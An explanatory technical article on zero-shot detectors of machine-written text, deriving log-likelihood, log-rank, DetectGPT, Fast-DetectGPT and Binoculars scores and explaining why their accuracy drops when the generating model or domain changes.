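# Why zero-shot detectors of AI-written text fail when the generating model or the domain changes

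## What zero-shot detectors measure and how they are judged

A zero-shot detector estimates whether a language model wrote a given text. It runs the text through a language model, often a small and freely available one, and records the probability that model assigns to each word. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trains the detector on texts labelled human or machine. The detector uses its language model unchanged, and only a cut-off on the score has to be set. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, list zero-shot detectors alongside classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, and watermarks, which the owner of the generating model must embed in the text as it is generated. The simplest zero-shot detectors just average the word probabilities, while later ones such as DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars compare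 them with a baseline.

### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In their example, a model might follow "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

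Sampling tokens directly from a model's probabilities tends to produce incoherent text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary that are each very unlikely but together are sampled fairly often. Most operators therefore adjust the probabilities before sampling, and three methods are common.

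- Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With t below 1 the favourites gain. At t = 0.5 the four words above move to 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, "all" and "the" remain, at 0.57 and 0.43.
- Top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 only "that" drops out, because the other three already sum to 0.92.

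Training also affects how widely a model spreads its probabilities. A base model has only learned to predict the next token, from a very large body of text. Developers then post-train it, using methods that include instruction tuning (further training on instructions paired with suitable responses) and reinforcement learning. Chat assistants are post-trained models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effect of post-training with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and can be read as the number of next tokens the model is in effect choosing among. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, post-training cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

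### The founding assumption

Zero-shot detection assumes that models pick likely words more often than people do, so machine text should be less surprising to a language model than human text. A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difference to the fact that a model reproduces the statistics of many writers at once, whereas an individual starts from something they mean to say. Holtzman and colleagues had earlier conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious because a passage of entirely predictable words would communicate poorly, and that natural text therefore regularly uses less probable, more informative words.

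*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a web tool that makes the assumption visible by colouring each word of a text by its rank in a model's list of likely next words. Green marks the top ten, yellow the top hundred, red the top thousand and purple everything below. A passage from the largest GPT-2 model (OpenAI's language model of that year), scored with the smallest, was nearly all green and yellow, with no purple. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple. Across the whole test set, human texts used words from outside the top hundred 2.41 times as often as machine texts did. The colours also helped 35 students tell real texts from generated ones, although their accuracy only rose from 54% to 72%, which is still unreliable.

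GLTR's test set was small, with 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources. Gehrmann and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to four of the sources and tested it on the other two, in every combination. When the classifier used only the average word probability, its accuracy averaged 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The spread was 0.25 either way, so the result depended heavily on which sources were in the test. Using the rank colours instead raised the average to 0.87 and cut the spread to 0.07.

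How a text was sampled also affects its score, even when the same model writes and scores it. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue thousands of web pages, then used the same model to compute the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a low value means predictable text.

| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 |
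| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 |
| Human | 12.38 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 |

A detector that flags low perplexity should easily catch the top-k text. It would barely separate the nucleus text from human writing, and it would tend to rank samples from the full distribution as more human than the human pages. Yet Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) also sampled from the full distribution in *DetectGPT*, and found that a random GPT-2 passage had a higher average log-probability than a random human news article 86% of the time. The choice of human text may explain some of the disagreement. Holtzman and colleagues used a held-out part of WebText, the collection on which GPT-2 trained, so their human text was the kind GPT-2 should predict best. Mitchell and colleagues used BBC news. If this is the reason, the gap that detectors exploit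 depends as much on the human text chosen for comparison as on the model.

### The source, the scorer and the human writers

Every test of a zero-shot detector involves a source model (S), which generates the machine texts; a scoring model (Q), which supplies the probabilities; and human writers, whose texts the detector should not flag. The literature also calls Q the surrogate, proxy or evaluator. Detection works as long as machine and human texts receive separate ranges of scores. An individual score depends only on Q and the words of the text, but the range for machine texts depends on S, its prompt and its sampling settings, and the range for human texts depends on who wrote them and about what.

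In the white-box setting, S and Q are the same model. Despite the name, Mitchell and colleagues require only that the detector can get the log-probability of a text from the source model, whose architecture and parameters may be undisclosed. In the black-box setting, the source model is unknown or closed, so another model does the scoring. Bao and colleagues justify this substitution by assuming that language models share characteristic features because all have trained on vast amounts of human writing. Researchers rely heavily on this assumption. For example, *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) uses GPT-2 to compute probabilities for texts by ChatGPT and Claude, on the ground that the resulting measurements transfer from one model to another. However, Mitchell and colleagues found that DetectGPT lost accuracy when a model other than the source did the scoring.

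Nearly all real use is black-box. A teacher with a suspicious essay does not know which model wrote it, if any did, and several of the most likely candidates are closed systems. Outsiders cannot use some of these to score a text, as Mitchell and colleagues pointed out about ChatGPT in 2023. Tufts and colleagues therefore ran their whole evaluation without giving any detector information about a text's source, and called this the most realistic case.

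Even if the person running a detector guesses the source model correctly, the missing prompt is a further difficulty. A chat model produces each word given everything before it, including the user's request and usually a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the conversation. The detector receives only the finished text, so it cannot reconstruct the probabilities from which the words were drawn. Gehrmann and colleagues listed hidden seed text among GLTR's possible limitations, and Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, treat the missing prompt as one of the main reasons current detectors degrade on text that a model wrote to instructions. White-box results with a known prompt are best read as an upper limit on what these methods can do.

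### Thresholds, AUROC and the catch rate

A detector's score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold, and a natural-looking choice such as 0.5 can work very badly. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures for this threshold from RAID, a large public benchmark of human and machine texts. GLTR flags 99.3% of the human texts as machine-written, Fast-DetectGPT flags 23.2%, and Binoculars flags none. The scores are not probabilities that a text is machine-written, so 0.5 has no special meaning for them. Evaluators instead choose the threshold that flags an agreed share of a collection of human texts, such as 5% or 1%. This share is the false-positive rate (FPR). The share of machine texts flagged at the same threshold is the true-positive rate (TPR), or catch rate. This method assumes that the threshold will flag the same share of other kinds of human text.

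Research papers most often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score human texts as more machine-like than machine texts.

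A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch very few machine texts when few false positives are allowed. For example, a detector might score 100 human texts and 100 machine texts, with 95 of the human texts below every machine text. The other five human texts are formulaic, such as standard contract clauses, and score above 90 of the machine texts and below the remaining ten. The detector ranks 95 × 100 + 5 × 10 = 9,550 of the 10,000 possible human–machine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.955. If the threshold may flag only 1% of the human texts, which here means one, it must lie above four of the five clauses. Only ten machine texts score above that threshold, so the detector catches 10% of machine texts. If the user accepted five false positives, the threshold could be low enough to catch every machine text.

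A school that ran this detector at the strict setting on 900 human-written essays and 100 machine-written ones could expect it to flag nine human-written essays and ten machine-written ones, so almost half of the flagged essays would be human-written.

Tufts and colleagues report that a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task caught fewer than 20% of machine texts at 1% FPR, and they argue that TPR at a fixed FPR should be the standard measure. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a benchmark of matched human and machine texts, uses TPR at 1% FPR as its primary measure and AUROC as its secondary one, because false accusations are harmful in education, science and the workplace. However, very few texts determine TPR at such a low FPR. Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at 1% FPR, but the test had only 150 human stories, so one or two of them fix the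 threshold. AUROC is steadier because it uses every text, which makes it useful for checking whether a signal exists at all, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should act on a detector's verdicts.

### The appeal of a detector without training

Classifiers that learn from labelled examples need large collections of human and AI-written text, and they tend to learn the peculiarities of those collections. Mitchell and colleagues compared DetectGPT with two classifiers that OpenAI had trained on millions of GPT-2 samples. The classifiers performed about as well as DetectGPT on English news, did clearly worse on medical answers and failed completely on German news. Developers would also have to gather new samples and retrain the classifiers whenever an important new model appeared. A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples or retraining, so anyone can download an open model and use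 it to score a text in any field, from any suspected source, on the day a new system comes out.

Zero-shot detectors can be applied to a new source model or domain without retraining, but their accuracy may not carry over. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports black-box results on texts from RAID, using one Llama model to score each text by its average log-probability. The AUROC is 0.96 on scientific abstracts by ChatGPT, 0.385 on abstracts by GPT-4, which is worse than guessing, and 0.79 on books by GPT-4. These results make it hard to accept without qualification the earlier claim by Bao and colleagues that zero-shot classifiers are "immune to domain-specific degradation". They also concede, among their paper's limitations, that no single scoring model can cover every language and domain.

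## How the scores are computed, from likelihood to probability curvature

All zero-shot scores start from the probabilities that the scoring model Q assigns at each position i of a text of L tokens, given the context cᵢ, which is all the text before that position. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also estimate what the score would be if the words were typical choices, and measure how far the text's actual score departs from this baseline.

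### Log-likelihood, rank and entropy

This example uses a toy model with a vocabulary of three words. After "She poured the tea into the", the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.7, "pot" 0.2 and "mug" 0.1. The logarithms are natural, so surprise is measured in nats.

| Word in the text | Probability | Surprise | Rank | Log of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| pot | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2 | 0.69 |
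| mug | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3 | 1.10 |

The log-likelihood score averages the log-probabilities of the tokens that occur in the text, xᵢ being the token at position i:

log-likelihood = (1/L) Σᵢ log Q(xᵢ | cᵢ)

Average log-likelihood is the average surprise with its sign reversed, so log-likelihood and perplexity rank texts identically. A higher value suggests that a machine wrote the text. The score counts a surprising word as evidence of a human writer wherever it occurs, but some words are hard to predict no matter who writes them. After "The winner's name was", almost every continuation has a low probability, so a machine-written text with many such positions will also get a low log-likelihood.

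Rank scores ignore the probability itself and use only the token's place rᵢ in Q's list of candidates, where 1 is the most likely:

rank = (1/L) Σᵢ rᵢ

log-rank = (1/L) Σᵢ log rᵢ

A lower average rank or log-rank suggests that a machine wrote the text. Because vocabularies are large, one odd token can dominate an average rank, and taking the logarithm reduces its effect. If 99 tokens of a text have rank 1 and the hundredth is a rare surname at rank 20,000, the average rank is 201, while the average log-rank is only 0.10. On the news articles that Mitchell and colleagues used, the AUROC was 0.76 for rank, 0.83 for log-likelihood and 0.87 for log-rank. Computing log-rank requires Q's full list of probabilities at each position, but some commercial interfaces return only the probability of the token in the text.

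Entropy is the average surprise Q's own distribution implies at each position, before anyone looks at which token comes next:

entropy = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ Q(v | cᵢ) log Q(v | cᵢ)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For the tea example it is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.80 nats, whether the text continues with "cup" or "mug". Entropy therefore measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, not how likely the actual next token was. It is a poor detector, and researchers disagree on whether high or low entropy indicates machine text. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to produce confident, low-entropy predictions. Mitchell and colleagues found the opposite more often than not, so they treated high entropy as the sign of machine text and got AUROCs of 0.57 on news, 0.57 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.38 on stories. The result on stories is below 0.5,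 which means low entropy was the better indicator there.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, combined two of these measures into the log-likelihood log-rank ratio, or LRR:

LRR = −Σᵢ log Q(xᵢ | cᵢ) / Σᵢ log rᵢ

DetectLLM describes the numerator of LRR as the model's absolute confidence in the tokens and the denominator as its relative confidence. Machine text usually has the higher ratio, even though it has less surprise and so a smaller numerator. DetectLLM tentatively explains this by suggesting that log-rank separates the two kinds of text more sharply than log-likelihood does. Suppose a human text averages 3.0 nats of surprise and a log-rank of 1.5, and a machine text averages 2.0 and 0.8. The machine text's log-rank is lower by nearly half but its surprise by only a third, so its ratio is 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the human text. In white-box tests on seven source models,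 LRR averaged an AUROC of 0.86 on news, 0.89 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.96 on stories, compared with 0.84, 0.81 and 0.95 for log-rank alone.

Descriptions of these baselines are sometimes wrong. *DetectRL* (2024), a detection benchmark, states that a higher average log-rank indicates machine text, when a lower one does. The main text of *DetectLLM* makes the same mistake, but its appendix gives the correct direction.

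### DetectGPT and the perturbation discrepancy

Mitchell and colleagues designed DetectGPT to compare a text with slightly altered versions of itself. They hypothesized that small rewrites of a model's text nearly always lower its probability under that model, while small rewrites of a human text may raise or lower it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Mask random two-word spans until the masks cover 15% of the words.
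2. Let T5, a language model that fills gaps in text, write new words into the masked spans.
3. Repeat this with fresh masks until there are about 100 variants.
4. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every variant under Q.
5. Subtract the variants' average from the original's value, then divide by the variants' standard deviation.

Without the final division, the result is the perturbation discrepancy:

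d(x) = log Q(x) − E[log Q(x̃)]

Here x is the text, x̃ a variant of it, and E the average over variants. Suppose a machine-written article has an average log-probability of −2.50 per token, and its variants average −2.62 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Dividing the discrepancy of 0.12 by the standard deviation gives a normalised score of 2.4. A human article might average −3.10 and its variants −3.11, with the same standard deviation, for a score of 0.2. The score depends on the drop from the original to its variants, so the human article's much lower probability does not enter it directly.

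The 15% mask rate follows BERT, an earlier model that learned by filling in masked words. Mitchell and colleagues tried spans of two, five and ten words on held-out news articles, found that two worked best, and used that length for every other kind of text. Accuracy improved with the number of variants up to about 100 and then levelled off. Dividing by the standard deviation typically raised the AUROC by 0.02.

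They also gave the discrepancy a geometric interpretation, which gives "probability curvature" its name. In this interpretation, texts are points in a continuous space of meanings, where a small step in any direction slightly changes the wording but keeps roughly the same content. Let f(x) be the log-probability of the text at point x. The Hessian H of f is the matrix of its second derivatives. The trace of H, written tr(H), is the sum of its diagonal entries and measures the overall curvature of f at x. At a peak, where a small step in any direction lowers f, the trace is negative.

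The derivation needs two standard tools. Hutchinson's estimator recovers the trace of a matrix from random vectors z whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

tr(H) = E[zᵀHz]

A finite difference then approximates the second derivative along z by comparing the values of f one step forward, one step back and at the starting point:

zᵀHz ≈ f(x + z) + f(x − z) − 2f(x)

If the noise is symmetric, so that z and −z are equally likely, the forward and backward terms have the same average. Substituting and rearranging gives:

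−½ tr(H) ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)]

The right-hand side has the form of the perturbation discrepancy, with x + z in place of the rewritten text. In one dimension, for example, f(x) = −x² has its peak at x = 0, where the second derivative is −2, so the left side is 1. Steps of +1 and −1 both lower f by 1, so the right side is also 1. On a straight slope such as f(x) = 3x, one step raises f by 3 and the other lowers it by 3, so the average difference is zero. DetectGPT's hypothesis is that machine texts lie near peaks of the model's log-probability, while human texts lie where it has no consistent shape.

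This interpretation rests on assumptions that nobody has verified for real rewrites. T5's replacements must behave like symmetric noise, with edits in opposite directions equally likely. The edits must also be small enough for the finite difference to hold, and the variants must remain natural text. Mitchell and colleagues stress the last condition because random changes to the tokens lower the log-probability of any text, human or not. The derivation explains only what the discrepancy measures, not why machine text should sit near a peak. The evidence that it does is empirical, since the distributions of the discrepancy differed clearly between 500 news articles and the outputs of four models.

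A simpler explanation does not involve geometry. When Q wrote the text, T5 replaces some of Q's words with its own, so the text's probability under Q should fall. In a human text, neither the original words nor the replacements came from Q, so there is less reason to expect the probability to change in a particular direction. This explanation also fits the drop in accuracy that Mitchell and colleagues saw when the scoring model had not generated the text.

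The main test of DetectGPT was white-box, meaning that each model scored the text it had generated. Five models, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, continued human texts from their first 30 tokens. On XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.87 for log-rank, the best of the earlier scores. The lead was smaller on Wikipedia paragraphs, at 0.92 against 0.87, and very small on stories, at 0.97 against 0.96. Text from GPT-NeoX was the hardest to detect. DetectGPT reached only 0.79 on its Wikipedia paragraphs and did slightly worse than log-rank on its stories.

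### The role of the refilling model

DetectGPT's score depends on T5 as well as on Q. If T5's replacements are clumsy, even the variants of human texts lose probability, and the gap between the scores of human and AI-written texts shrinks. Mitchell and colleagues found that larger refilling models improved detection, whatever the size of the source model. Filling the blanks with random tokens worked badly.

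Su and colleagues measured how much the choice of refilling model matters, averaging over six source models and three datasets. With 100 variants, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.921 using the three-billion-parameter version of T5 and 0.845 using the smaller T5-large. The larger model still reached 0.867 with only ten variants, so using more variants did not make up for the smaller model. Their own adaptation of the method, the normalised perturbed log-rank (NPR), divides the average log-rank of the rewritten texts by the log-rank of the original. Its AUROC fell about half as much as DetectGPT's when they switched to the smaller T5. With the two smallest versions of T5, however, NPR did worse than LRR, which needs no rewriting, even when NPR used 50 to 100 variants.

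DetectGPT can also fail in a new domain because of its refilling model, T5, which may rephrase specialised text poorly even if Q predicts that text well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for weaker results on PubMedQA, a set of expert answers to biomedical questions. When the source was Jurassic-2 Jumbo, a 175-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, DetectGPT scored 0.77 on PubMedQA and 0.84 on both news and stories. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it cannot fully account for the drop, because plain log-likelihood, which involves no refilling, also scored lower on PubMedQA (0.55) than on news (0.61) and stories (0.67). Long passages may cause similar trouble, because the implementation fills all the gaps in one pass and T5 may make mistakes when there are more than about 20.

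Rewriting is also slow. Su and colleagues estimate the time per text as n × t_p + (n + 1) × t_m, where n is the number of variants, t_p the time to produce one and t_m the time to score a text. They measured t_p as 0.10 seconds for the large T5 and t_m as 0.06 seconds for GPT-2 XL, so using 100 variants takes about 16 seconds per text, compared with 0.06 seconds for log-likelihood.

### Fast-DetectGPT and conditional probability curvature

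DetectGPT has to run Q again for each variant because the replaced words become part of the context for everything after them. Bao and colleagues avoided these repeated runs by leaving the context unchanged. At each position, Fast-DetectGPT keeps the original words up to that point and compares the next token with others that could have appeared there. In the tea example, it compares "cup" with "pot" and "mug" after "She poured the tea into the", then moves to the next position with "cup" still in place. One run of the model gives the probabilities of every alternative at every position.

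A sampling model R proposes the alternatives and the scoring model Q evaluates them. The conditional probability curvature is:

curvature = (log Q(x) − μ) / σ

Here log Q(x) is the total log-probability of the text, μ is the average total for the alternatives, and σ is their standard deviation. Bao and colleagues at first estimated μ and σ from 10,000 random draws per position, which takes one line of code because each position is independent. The draws are not necessary, however, since both quantities have exact formulas:

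μ = Σᵢ μᵢ, where μᵢ = Σᵥ R(v | cᵢ) log Q(v | cᵢ)

σ² = Σᵢ [Σᵥ R(v | cᵢ) (log Q(v | cᵢ))² − μᵢ²]

The exact version was about as accurate as the sampled one and roughly 10% faster.

In the white-box setting, one model usually serves both roles, so R and Q are the same. Then −μ is the total entropy, and the numerator is log-likelihood plus entropy, two scores that detectors had used separately for years. *When Less is More* (2026) derives the same identity for each token and uses the average gap between expected and observed surprise as a separate detector, without dividing by σ.

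In the toy model, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80 nats. If the text has "cup", whose surprise is 0.36, the numerator gains 0.80 − 0.36, which is 0.45 when computed from unrounded values. "Pot" would contribute −0.81 and "mug" −1.50. If a thousand tokens were equally likely at some position, each would contribute zero, because its surprise of 6.9 nats would equal the entropy. Plain log-likelihood would count the same token as strong evidence that a human wrote the text.

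Bao and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of individual tokens in ChatGPT's news articles had a standard deviation of 2.19, which fell to 1.63 when they added the entropy. Dividing by σ contributed much less, raising the average AUROC by only 0.002, compared with 0.017 for the same step in DetectGPT. Wang and colleagues also found that dropping the division made a negligible difference. Its main use may be to put scores from different models and datasets on a similar scale.

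The term "curvature" is used more loosely here than in DetectGPT. The alternatives are separate substitutions, each fitted to the original context, and may not form a readable text when combined. A machine text also doesn't sit at a peak of the conditional probability, although Bao and colleagues describe it that way. The peak would be a text with the most likely token at every position, and a sampled text contains many less likely tokens. The toy model picks "pot" or "mug" three times in ten, and either choice lowers the score.

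The toy model's average contribution is zero, apart from rounding: 0.7 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 1.50 = 0. The same is true at every position for any probabilities, because entropy is defined as the average surprise. When one model both samples the alternatives and scores them, a text drawn directly from that model's probabilities and scored with its full context should therefore have a curvature close to zero on average. Bao and colleagues report that machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts around 0. To reach 3, machine texts must be more predictable than Q's own unmodified samples would be. This could happen if the sampling settings favoured likely tokens, or if Q spread its probabilities more widely than the source model did. AUROC is unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the values 3 and 0 are not fixed properties of machine and human writing.

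In the white-box setting, Fast-DetectGPT nevertheless averaged an AUROC of 0.989 across five source models and three datasets (news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories), against 0.955 for DetectGPT. Bao and colleagues call this a relative improvement of about 75%, meaning that Fast-DetectGPT closed about three quarters of the gap between DetectGPT's score and a perfect 1.0. On the news texts from all five models, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours) and Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds, about 340 times faster.

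Bao and colleagues ran the same white-box comparison on other models, and the results were much lower for Llama with 13 billion parameters.

| Score | Average AUROC, five original sources | Average AUROC, Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.505 | 0.603 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.868 | 0.664 |
| Log-rank | 0.899 | 0.706 |
| LRR | 0.930 | 0.797 |
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.732 |
| NPR | 0.965 | 0.752 |
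| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.936 |

On Wikipedia paragraphs, DetectGPT's AUROC for Llama was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Each model scored its own text in this test, so a mismatch between source and scorer cannot explain the drop. Size alone cannot explain it either, because GPT-NeoX is larger than this Llama model and was easier to detect. Su and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.47 for the same combination. The impressive early results came mostly from one generation of models.

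The choice of sampling model also affects accuracy. In a test on text from three source models, using each source for both sampling and scoring gave an average of 0.9925. Sampling all the alternatives from GPT-J, the largest of the three, raised the average to 0.9945, while sampling them from GPT-2 lowered it to 0.9743. Bao and colleagues concluded that a stronger sampling model can help even when the source model is available. Their black-box configuration uses GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo for scoring.

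### Binoculars and cross-perplexity

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar correction to address a different problem. Unusual prompts can make machine text look human, so the method divides the surprise of the text by a baseline computed from two language models.

That baseline is a cross-entropy. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, explain the term through coding: it is the average length of the message needed to encode samples from one distribution with a code designed for another. In a detector, one model R provides the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and Q provides the surprise of each:

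cross-entropy = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ R(v | cᵢ) log Q(v | cᵢ)

Hans and colleagues call this the log cross-perplexity. In the tea example, suppose R gives "cup" 0.6, "pot" 0.25 and "mug" 0.15, while Q still gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 1.61 + 0.15 × 2.30, or 0.96 nats. Of this, 0.94 is R's entropy. The remaining 0.02 is the KL divergence, the extra surprise due to the difference between the two models' predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Wang and colleagues use this split to analyse the detectors because the baseline can change when the models' predictions become more or less certain, or when they become more or less similar to each other.

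The Binoculars score is the ratio of the two quantities:

Binoculars = average surprise under Q / cross-entropy of R and Q

In the default version, Q is Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model post-trained to follow instructions, and R is Falcon-7B, the base model it came from. (The paper's general formula swaps the two models' roles in the denominator, but the default configuration and the accompanying explanation match the version above.) The models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because the calculation multiplies their probabilities for the same token at the same position.

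Low scores indicate machine-written text, so anyone computing an AUROC has to reverse the sign first, as Thorat and Caines (2025) note in *DACTYL*. Human texts average about 1, and Hans and colleagues set a general threshold of 0.901. The opening chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* has an average surprise of 2.72 and a cross-entropy of 2.75, so it scores 0.99 and is classified as human. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" is very predictable to Falcon, with an average surprise of 1.12 nats per token, while an unreleased Dylan song has 3.30. A detector using surprise alone would place them far apart, but dividing by their cross-entropies, 1.22 and 3.27, gives scores of 0.92 and 1.01, both on the human side. Dividing does not correct enough for the US Constitution, which language models have largely memorised. It scores 0.668 / 0.879 = 0.76, and Binoculars labels it machine-written.

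Hans and colleagues state that the method works only if R and Q resemble each other more than either resembles a human writer. The two models should also be close in ability, whereas some text-generation methods contrast a strong model with a weak one. Using Falcon-7B in both places was competitive, but somewhat worse than the default. They also trained Falcon-7B on instructions for up to 500 steps and paired the result with the original. Detection improved almost steadily with further training, though the finished Falcon-7B-Instruct remained the best partner. Some difference between the models therefore seems useful, although the paper has no derivation of how much.

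How much the ratio improves on perplexity alone depends on how detection is measured. On news articles by people and ChatGPT, perplexity under Falcon had an AUROC of 0.99, so the ratio could add almost nothing. But at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, perplexity detected 65% of the machine texts, cross-perplexity alone detected 4%, and Binoculars detected 95%. The dataset had 2,500 human articles, and 0.01% of that is a quarter of an article, so the threshold could not flag any of them.

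### Subtracting, dividing and the effect of length

Fast-DetectGPT with two models and Binoculars both compare the cross-entropy with the average surprise. As Wang and colleagues show, the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT is L times the difference between the two, whereas Binoculars takes their ratio. They group both with DetectGPT as "dual-model" detectors, since each takes its baseline from a second model. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* treats DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT as approximate likelihood ratios, because subtracting one log-probability from another is the same as dividing the probabilities. Binoculars divides the logarithms themselves, so its score does not have this form.

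A positive difference always goes with a ratio below 1, so both scores show whether a text is more or less surprising than the baseline. But they can rank two texts differently. Suppose a plain set of instructions has a surprise of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 1.0, and an inventive story has 2.0 and 2.6. By subtraction, the story looks more machine-like, because its difference is 0.6 against 0.5 for the instructions. By division, the instructions look more machine-like, because their ratio is 0.50 against 0.77 for the story. Neither operation is correct in general, because subtraction works only if a given number of nats means the same in predictable and unpredictable writing, and division works only if the gap should grow in proportion to the baseline.

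Fast-DetectGPT divides by σ, which makes its score depend on text length. The numerator is a sum over tokens, so it grows in proportion to L, while σ grows only with the square root of L. If each token contributes 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a text of 100 tokens scores 20 / 10 = 2, and a text of 400 tokens in the same style scores 80 / 20 = 4. This helps detection because longer texts provide more evidence, and Bao and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with length. But a threshold chosen on long articles will miss many short ones. Binoculars averages over tokens in both parts of its ratio, so length does not raise or lower its score in this way, but scores still vary more among short texts.

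## Why the score depends on which model wrote the text

A source model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, but a detector uses the probabilities of a scoring model. If the two models assign different probabilities, the scoring model may give low probability to words that the source model often generates. A short derivation shows how much this difference changes the detector's score, and when it makes machine text look more human than human text.

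### The average score of text from another model

At one position in a text, let S(v) be the probability that the source picks token v, and Q(v) the probability that the scoring model gives it. Both depend on the context, which the notation leaves out. S already includes the effects of the prompt, the temperature and any truncation. To get the average log-probability of the source's choice under Q, weight each log Q(v) by how often the source picks v:

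average log-probability = Σᵥ S(v) log Q(v)

Since log Q(v) equals log S(v) minus log (S(v)/Q(v)), the sum splits in two:

Σᵥ S(v) log Q(v) = Σᵥ S(v) log S(v) − Σᵥ S(v) log (S(v)/Q(v))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of S with its sign reversed. The second is the KL divergence of S from Q, written KL(S‖Q). So:

average log-probability = −H(S) − KL(S‖Q)

Text from S therefore gets a high log-likelihood if S puts most of its probability on a few tokens and Q also assigns those tokens high probability. The penalty KL(S‖Q) is largest when S often produces tokens to which Q assigns low probability.

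The same algebra applies to human text. Nobody can write down the probabilities with which people choose words, but P can stand for the pattern of choices in a given collection of human writing. Its average log-probability is −H(P) − KL(P‖Q). Entropy plus KL divergence is the cross-entropy, so log-likelihood ranks machine text as more machine-like, on average, only if human text has the higher cross-entropy under Q:

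H(P) + KL(P‖Q) > H(S) + KL(S‖Q)

The way developers train S and Q does not guarantee this condition. In the white-box setting, with unmodified sampling and the full context, KL(S‖Q) is zero. With any other scorer it is positive, so the condition holds only if the source's lower entropy or Q's poor fit to human writing offsets it.

### What a baseline corrects and what it leaves

Fast-DetectGPT with a single model adds Q's entropy to the log-probability. For text from S, the average numerator per token becomes:

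mean numerator = H(Q) − H(S) − KL(S‖Q)

The correction removes the effect of the context's difficulty, but not the penalty for disagreement. The toy model from the tea example shows how this affects four writers who choose among its three words with different probabilities.

| Writer | cup / pot / mug | Entropy | KL from Q | Mean log-probability under Q | Mean numerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
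| Source sharper than Q | 0.9 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 | −0.50 | +0.31 |
| Source identical to Q | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Human writers | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.09 | −1.12 | −0.32 |
| Source that prefers "pot" | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | −1.43 | −0.63 |

The source that prefers "pot" has the same entropy as Q because it uses the same three probabilities in a different order, so its entire deficit of 0.63 is KL divergence. Its text would have a mean score of zero if the detector used this source as its scorer, but with Q as the scorer, its mean is lower than the human writers'.

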